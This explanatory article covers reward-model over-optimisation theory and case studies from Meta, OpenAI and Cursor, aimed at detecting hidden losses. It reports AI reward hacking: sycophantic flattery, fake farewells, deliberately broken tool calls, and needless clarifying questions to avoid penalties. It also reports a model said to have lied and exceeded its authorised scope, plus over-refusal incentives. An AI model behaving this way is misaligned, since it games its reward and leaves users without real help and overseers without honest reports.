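# Checking whether gains in a learned reward hide losses in latency, cost, safety and grounding

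## What is a learned reward, and why can it rise while the system gets worse?

A learned reward is a score that a second model, the reward model, gives to an AI system's outputs. Developers train the reward model on human preferences, user reactions or other feedback so that it can estimate how good an output is. They use it because qualities such as helpfulness are slow and expensive to check by hand, and a system under development produces far more outputs than anyone can read. Developers can then tune the system to raise the score.

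Tuning that raises a system's learned reward can also make the system slower to respond, more expensive to run, less safe, or worse at grounding, which means keeping to the documents it should rely on. The reward may not reflect any of these losses. Developers therefore have reason to measure these other quantities before they replace the current version with a tuned one, and to decide in advance how much worse each may get. How the losses arise depends on how people build the reward and how hard they optimize for it.

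### Training a reward model

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many people do this many thousands of times. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard next step. Developers fit a model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, r, and they link the numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

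P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds. If A leads by one point, it has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and if it leads by three points, the chance is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding ten to every score changes nothing. Each score also combines everything that swayed the raters, which will include length, layout and a confident tone as well as accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this compression. Their example is a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

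### Optimising a policy against the score

The policy is the model whose behaviour the developers want to improve. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the policy's distance from that point.

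Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model's parameters. It draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as competitive with reinforcement learning, though it needs more computation for every answer.

This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y that π generates. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI illustrates it with a new policy that draws from the old one until an output lands in a favoured subset. The KL is then minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the old policy, so restricting a model to outputs it originally produced one time in sixteen gives a KL of log 16, or about 2.8 nats.

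Best-of-16 is a softer restriction than that. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and only about 10 for n = 60,000. Researchers treated this formula as exact for years, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat, as is generally true of long free text, but it can be far too high for short answers. With two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit.

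### The gold-reward experiment

Over-optimisation means pushing a policy so far towards a learned reward that the quality the reward is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Researchers had often noticed this before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

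The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, and the gold score R counted from its starting level, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the true gain builds up and β how fast it erodes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold near the origin. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the outcome of a run up to n = 60,000.

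Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more gently. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 scarcely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect; Lambert puts the factor at roughly ten in *Lecture 9* of a course on the method. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how strongly two methods have optimised the reward.

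The experiment used a gold model in place of a person, and Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation that it did not test for any gap between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small model and the gold model could share mistakes that no human rater would make. The experiment also could not show what happens when a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model, because its policies were too weak to do so.

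Some evidence comes from human preference data. Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. Lambert reports in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This check is weaker than it looks, because two halves of one dataset will share the raters' biases. Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns higher rewards on new prompts too, so testing it on fresh prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

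The pattern also appeared in later experiments with direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the d(α − β log d) curve still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

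The newest version of the experiment tests how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or the KL budget, so a budget much larger than log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. The measured peaks followed √log M closely, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. Either way, more data helps slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or with a policy that is actually trained.

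### Why the curve turns, and when it does not

An imperfect reward does not have to produce a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward that equals the true one plus a constant, which is numerically wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly.

Random noise in the learned reward isn't enough to make the true reward fall as the score rises. Picking the highest-scoring output favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance, so part of the apparent gain is false. But Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is normal and independent of a normally distributed true reward, the true reward still rises with the score, only more slowly. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half of each apparent gain is real. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to get worse where the scores are high. Gao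 and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps.

How often the learned reward makes extreme errors therefore matters a great deal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error. If both have light tails (extreme values are very rare), the error is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty lets utility rise without limit. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet have no better utility, because extreme scores are common enough that a policy can favour them while changing very little. The open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, but this is only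 partly reassuring because they doubt that real errors are independent of utility.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n, with some regularity conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how true quality varies with the score.

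In one experiment, they built a reward that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring outputs, where they reversed the relationship. With the error confined to the top 5 per cent, a softer selection rule achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached 50. Among 50 draws, the chance that at least one falls in the top 5 per cent is 92 per cent, and best-of-n then always chooses from there. A reward model that is right about nearly all outputs can therefore still be wrong about nearly all the selected ones.

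### Qualities the reward gets wrong and qualities it leaves out

Wahi counts a reward as wrong when the evaluator misjudges a requirement it tries to measure or leaves a requirement out. The curves above show the first kind of error, because the reward model was supposed to track the gold score and failed to do so at high scores.

A learned reward usually omits response time. A rater who compares two finished texts can't tell how long either took to generate, and a reward model that takes only the prompt and response as input has no timing data either. Omission needs a different remedy from wrong assessment, because more comparisons and a larger reward model reduce wrong assessment but don't supply a quantity that is missing from the data. The gold model in Gao's experiment also scored only text, so a policy could have tripled its response time without changing either curve.

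In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system whose attributes compete under a shared constraint, with an optimiser whose objective counts only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum, because whatever those attributes were using can go to the ones that count. Real systems seldom reach this extreme, but a modest correlation is enough for a loss to occur, even without that kind of competition or an optimiser run to its limit.

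### Slower, though nothing rewarded slowness

Suppose that across the responses a policy might give to a prompt, reward and latency are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Longer answers would be an obvious reason for a positive ρ, since they take longer to generate and raters tend to like them. The latency of any one response can then be split into a part that follows the reward and a remainder that is independent of it:

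latency = mean latency + ρ × (SD of latency) × (reward in standard units) + remainder

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward. The remainder has nothing to do with the choice, so it still averages zero. The reward in standard units is now the largest of n standard normal draws. Hence

rise in mean latency = ρ × (SD of latency) × (expected maximum of n standard normals)

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) states the general result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for the expected maximum. A University of Washington table lists 1.70 for n = 14, and the value for n = 16 is about 1.77. For illustration, if ρ is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 2 seconds, best-of-16 adds 0.3 × 2 × 1.77, or about 1.1 seconds,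 to the average.

| n | Expected maximum | KL, upper bound (nats) | Rise in mean latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 1.94 |

More than half of the delay at n = 1,000 is already present at n = 16. The delay begins with the second draw, when the true quality of the answers may well be improving. The spread of latencies hardly changes (by Pham's formula it stays at about 1.9 seconds), so there is no group of conspicuously slow responses to reveal the shift.

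Latency here means the time the chosen response took to generate. A live service that draws sixteen candidates per request must wait for the slowest one, even if it chooses another. The calculation fits better where developers train the next policy on the chosen responses, as Meta did with Llama 2 according to Beirami and colleagues, and the new policy learns to produce similar ones.

A similar formula covers idealised reinforcement learning, where the best policy for a given KL penalty reweights the old policy's outputs by an exponential of their reward. If reward and latency are jointly normal, that reweighting raises mean latency by ρ × (SD of latency) × √(2 KL). Plotted against d, the axis that Gao and colleagues used, this increase is a straight line from the origin, so it has no peak. A developer who stopped a run where the gold score was highest would still keep all the latency added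 by then.

Assuming a normal distribution is convenient but inaccurate for latencies, which cannot be negative and tend to have a long tail of slow responses. This is less of a problem when estimating average latency, which requires only a normally distributed reward and a straight-line relation between reward and average latency. The formula is unreliable for the slowest few per cent of requests.

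The reward may not be normally distributed either. If it were uniform, the best of 16 would lie 1.53 standard deviations above the mean and the delay would be 0.9 seconds. With an exponential distribution, those figures would be 2.38 standard deviations and 1.4 seconds. Kwa and colleagues ran one open reward model on text from a Llama chat model and found roughly normal scores, skewed slightly to the left. For a reward with that distribution, the normal figure of 1.77 is a reasonable guess, though perhaps a little high.

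A curved relation between reward and latency makes the estimate less accurate still. A correlation of 0.3 could come entirely from quick, useless answers that score badly, with no link among the good ones, and then best-of-16 would add much less than a second. If the link is strongest among the top scorers, it would add more. The correlation must also be measured among responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n selects from those responses. Hard prompts may take longer and earn lower scores, so data pooled over many prompts could show a negative correlation even when the correlation within each prompt is positive.

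The assumption is least likely to hold under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can return only answers the old policy could have produced, but training changes the policy, and after enough of it the answers may be longer than any in the sample used to estimate ρ. Gao and colleagues saw something similar in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

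## What have reward gains hidden in deployed products?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor each trained a product on its users' reactions, and each reported that the product had become worse in a way the reward did not reflect. Meta rewarded its chatbot for heart emojis, OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewarded its coding model according to how programmers responded to its work.

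These accounts come from the companies themselves, which chose the figures to publish. Outsiders can't rerun tests that depend on private traffic. Only the OpenAI case has detailed outside reporting, which differs from the company's version in places.

### Heart emojis at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model, P[Love], that estimates how likely a response is to get one. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples, 10 per cent of which had hearts.

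They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active in the second week. When the share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up ratings. But people who already like the chatbot will probably both leave hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that a model trained to attract hearts would keep more users.

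Han and colleagues knew that P[Love] gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal, and that filtering the training data barely helped. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so they expected it to improve only tone or style. They therefore trained the policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, on two other reward models as well, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. They kept these weights fixed and gave P[Love] a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The training repeatedly updated the policy on best-of-4 selections, with a KL penalty.

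Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The table combines the results of that live test with measurements of the models' responses.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, share of responses | 0.100% | 0.110% (+9.7%) | 0.128% (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
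| Follow-up questions | baseline | about half | about half |
| Response length | baseline | +1% | −2% |

Tripling the weight nearly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. The size of that loss is hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores like these have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them would change the 16 per cent figure. The four-to-one ratio would stay the same, because the constant would change both percentages by the same factor.

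Han and colleagues report that safety scores also fell, by a similar amount at both weights, but they give no figure in their text. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 recovered most of the lost helpfulness but apparently little of the lost safety. A developer who tuned the weight on helpfulness alone would have missed the remaining safety loss.

The paper's abstract reports the 28 per cent rise and warns that optimising for positive reactions invites reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score it. It doesn't mention the fall in helpfulness. The introduction says the method produced up to 28 per cent more love reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain lost 16 per cent on helpfulness. The description comes closer to fitting the version with a weight of 0.1, which gained 9.7 per cent in love reactions but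 also lost some helpfulness and safety.

The policy trained at the highest weight exploited the reward by saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time.

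These farewells can explain only a little of the gain. Even if the extra farewells, which made up 2.1 per cent of messages, received hearts at twice the average rate, a generous assumption for misplaced farewells, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2 per cent. The actual rise was 28 per cent. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing the farewells would have fixed the most visible fault but left most of the change in behaviour.

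Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3, and judged 0.1 a healthy balance. But at 0.1 the share of responses with "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved, without the obvious repetition that a person would notice when reading a few conversations. Fewer follow-up questions may be a good thing if the old ones were padding, but it could also mean that users who needed more help didn't get it, and counting the questions can't show which happened.

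Answer length hardly changed, because Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that P[Love] scores correlated only weakly with length. Selecting for the reward should therefore add little delay from longer answers, but Han and colleagues don't report latency itself.

#### What the live test could show

The live test measured how often users left hearts, so it could confirm that training on predicted hearts produced real ones but could not detect a loss of helpfulness. Evidence of that loss came from separate helpfulness scores, and the evidence about farewells came from reading and counting.

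The 9.7 per cent gain is also uncertain. With a million prompts per version, it amounts to about 97 extra hearts on top of 1,000, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, although they had assigned users, not prompts, to versions. If some users leave many hearts, the true interval is wider and might include zero. This error matters less for the 28 per cent gain, because its interval of roughly 19 to 37 per cent is much further from zero.

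Before training any policy on P[Love], Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged each version's P[Love] scores over its responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared these averages with the change in love reactions when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that P[Love] could help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

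However, Meta had not directly optimised any of those ten versions for love reactions. Their scores differed for the ordinary reasons that one chatbot is more likeable than another. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, so a correlation among models not optimised for the score doesn't show that the score stays valid after optimisation. The live test is somewhat reassuring, because hearts rose in the order that the scores predicted. But it covered only two optimised versions, and it showed only that P[Love] still predicted hearts, not that hearts still indicated satisfied users. Meta could have examined that by comparing retention across the three versions. Han and colleagues leave optimising for retention to future work.

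### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too agreeable to the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes flattery and more worrying behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

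OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and their weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

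It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In statements collected by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI staff member said that the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) that had unintended effects. The thumbs ratings are still the most likely cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the teams investigating the update found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

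#### The checks before launch

OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. It evaluated hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls vibe checks. A small share of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions.

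OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

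The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly on the same signal. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up during training, they will do the same in the test. A larger test would have measured that preference more precisely, but it would not have shown that it was the wrong thing to measure.

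Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times story. Four employees said the winning version, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in extravagant language.

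The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether OpenAI had identified the sycophancy before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to three employees in the Times report, Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The concern may never have entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI knew of the problem before launch and lacked a procedure that would let such a concern outweigh good metrics.

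#### Which version OpenAI went back to

Users complained almost at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the update was not working as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The decisive test of the update therefore took place in a product with around 500 million weekly users.

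OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates made the model too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose GG's gains over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding.

A check that compares a new model with the one in use can pass an unacceptable model if the one in use is already too sycophantic. A comparison with GG could have caught the extra flattery in HH, but it would have passed a successor exactly as sycophantic as GG.

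### What OpenAI has reported since the rollback

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

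That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first detailed results. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

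These figures show that OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy and, by its own measure, had reduced it substantially. They don't show that OpenAI applied the blocking rule, because the card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have blocked the launch. OpenAI had also made reducing sycophancy a training target, so a good score is weaker evidence than before. The results from real traffic help because they come from ordinary conversations rather than a fixed set of prompts.

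The same card reports that GPT-5's main model did statistically significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI still launched the model. Reviewers had judged the sexual-exploitation outputs to be of low severity, and OpenAI noted that another of its models performed similarly on threatening hate speech and promised further work on both categories. The launch may have been reasonable, but it shows that a measured loss didn't automatically stop a release.

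OpenAI later described new evaluation sets in an October 2025 addendum to the system card, where it also compared the default model from August with an updated one. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. Return visits had counted in favour of HH in April, so a company pursuing that goal would still have reason to welcome another version like it.

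A stronger example of a blocked launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

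*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up that expected improvement by cancelling it. The decision fits the new 2025 rules, which listed deception as a reason to block a launch, but that doesn't prove the rules caused it. The risks had also changed by 2026, because a model that exceeds its authority while working alone can do damage that a flattering chatbot can't.

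### Five-hour training cycles at Cursor

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions as they work, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs the new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, through a set of evaluations and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

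Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. The fall in latency is a counterexample to the calculation in the previous section. Training on user reactions doesn't have to slow a system down, and it may speed one up if users dislike waiting and the reward reflects that. But Jackson and colleagues don't explain what made Composer faster. They also don't give sample sizes or confidence intervals, or say whether the latency figure is an average or describes the slowest requests.

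Frequent releases make regressions harder to detect. A checkpoint every five hours adds up to about 34 a week. If each one lost 0.1 per cent on some measure, the loss would probably look like noise every time, yet it would exceed 3 per cent after a week. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would catch this decline, which would be missed if each were compared only with the one before it.

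#### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. An attempt that ended in an invalid call could therefore never earn a negative reward, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

As an invented example, suppose that success earns a reward of +1 and failure earns −1. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average. A broken call earns zero because Cursor discards it, so breaking the call earns a higher average reward than trying whenever p is below one half.

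The discarded examples played no part in training, so the model probably learned this indirectly. Each failure made similar attempts less probable, and that probability had to move to other outputs. Some of it could go to broken calls, which were not penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Under the illustrative rule, they would then receive −1, so even an attempt with a poor chance of success would be worth making.

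#### Needless clarifying questions

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer came from the edits it made. If it asked the user a question first, there was no edit to judge, so it avoided any penalty for bad code. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, so banning questions would have been the wrong fix. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking too many questions never became the worse choice.

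Suppose Composer receives 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard. Users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the hard ones. If Composer attempts every request, users keep 54 + 16 = 70 edits. If the reward is +1 for a kept edit, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for a question, the average is 0.40 per request.

Now suppose Composer asks a question on every hard request and the user gives up. It makes 60 edits, and users keep 54 of them. The average reward rises to 0.48 and the share of edits that users keep rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but users get 16 fewer useful edits.

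In this example, the edit rate, the share of responses in which Composer changes any code, falls from 100 to 60 per cent. In Cursor's real data it was dropping steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, and the rate then stabilised. The edit rate revealed the problem because it tracked how often Composer made an edit that could be judged, which an average over completed edits leaves out.

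The same reasoning applies to Cursor's headline result, a 2.28 per cent rise in edits that persist. This is an improvement if the figure counts persistent edits per request. If it is the share of Composer's edits that persist, avoiding hard requests would also raise it. Jackson and colleagues don't define the denominator, but reporting the edit rate for both versions would remove most of the doubt.

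### What exposed each problem

Meta found the loss of helpfulness through a second set of scores, and its staff found the misplaced farewells by reading responses. OpenAI's testers sensed the problem before launch, but the company changed its decision only after public complaints. Cursor found the needless questions through a simple count of the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls, but counting discarded examples could have revealed them.

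The improvement in the rewarded reaction did not reveal the loss in any of these cases. Meta trained for hearts and then counted hearts in its live test, and OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings in its own. Such tests are still worth running because they can catch a reward model that fails to predict real reactions, but they can't show that those reactions are a poor guide.

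Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. This is plausible for code, where a bad edit causes trouble soon after the user accepts it. It is less convincing for conversation, where users may reward behaviour that pleases them but does them no good. Meta's users gave hearts to cheerful farewells, and OpenAI's test users preferred a model that flattered them.

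Another OpenAI case suggests why people need to read outputs as well as run automatic checks. A reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Training then spread the habit to other modes.

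OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model. Developers can easily count a word once they know which one to count, but few would have thought to track "goblin" or "bye" beforehand.

An advantage of counting is that it can pick up gradual changes. A person reading a hundred of Meta's responses would expect to see fewer than one "bye" from the baseline and about two from the version with a weight of 0.1. Nobody could reliably notice that difference by eye, but it is unmistakable in a count over a million responses. Changes in the edit rate at Cursor are similarly hard to notice by reading, because any single clarifying question can look sensible.

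These cases are a biased sample because they include only problems that somebody noticed and a company chose to describe. We can't use them to estimate how often a reward gain hides a loss that nobody finds. Only Cursor published a latency figure. None of the three companies gave the cost of completing a task, and none measured whether answers stayed faithful to their sources, even though Meta knew its reward model was bad at recognising factual responses.

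## Which dimensions should be checked beside the reward?

A guardrail metric is a quantity that must not get worse by more than a stated amount when developers optimise a system for something else. OpenAI had no such metric for sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Developers can't measure everything, so they need a way to decide beforehand which losses are likely or serious enough to watch for.

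Teams can start by listing what the reward leaves out and then measuring which behaviours it favours. They also add whatever users, contracts or the law require, and a few easily computed counts that give early warning of problems. By then the list is usually too long, and they have to cut it.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward model that receives only a prompt and a response has no data on response time, the price of the computation, or whether the user later acted on a wrong answer. If the system looks up documents but the reward model doesn't receive them, the reward model also can't check the answer against them. Each of these gaps may need its own metric.

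Some outputs never reach the scorer, such as Cursor's discarded tool calls. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes another case, in which bias tests filter out refusals before scoring. If a model refuses more often when a question mentions a particular nationality, such a test doesn't detect it. Reporting the number of excluded outputs beside each average would reveal the difference.

People can sometimes find the problem in a rule-based reward by reading its rules. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that depends on a request's risk label but not on its image. If the label is "ambiguous", refusing earns 2.0 points and answering earns 0.5. Anyone training on that reward should track the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

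Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a scoring rule that gave a perfect 1.0 to any agent that returned an entire code repository. The rule measured recall, the share of relevant material returned, and ignored irrelevant material. Jarmak withdrew the rule the next day. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out the same flaw in rewards for tool use, where extra calls raise the chance of matching the expected ones and carry no penalty. A developer using such a reward should also count tool calls.

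### Which behaviours the reward favours

A learned reward has no written rules to read, so developers have to test it to find out what it favors. They can sample several responses per prompt from the baseline, the version now in use, and correlate the reward scores with length, refusals, tool calls and tone. They can count tool calls from logs, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style by counting characters and paragraph breaks.

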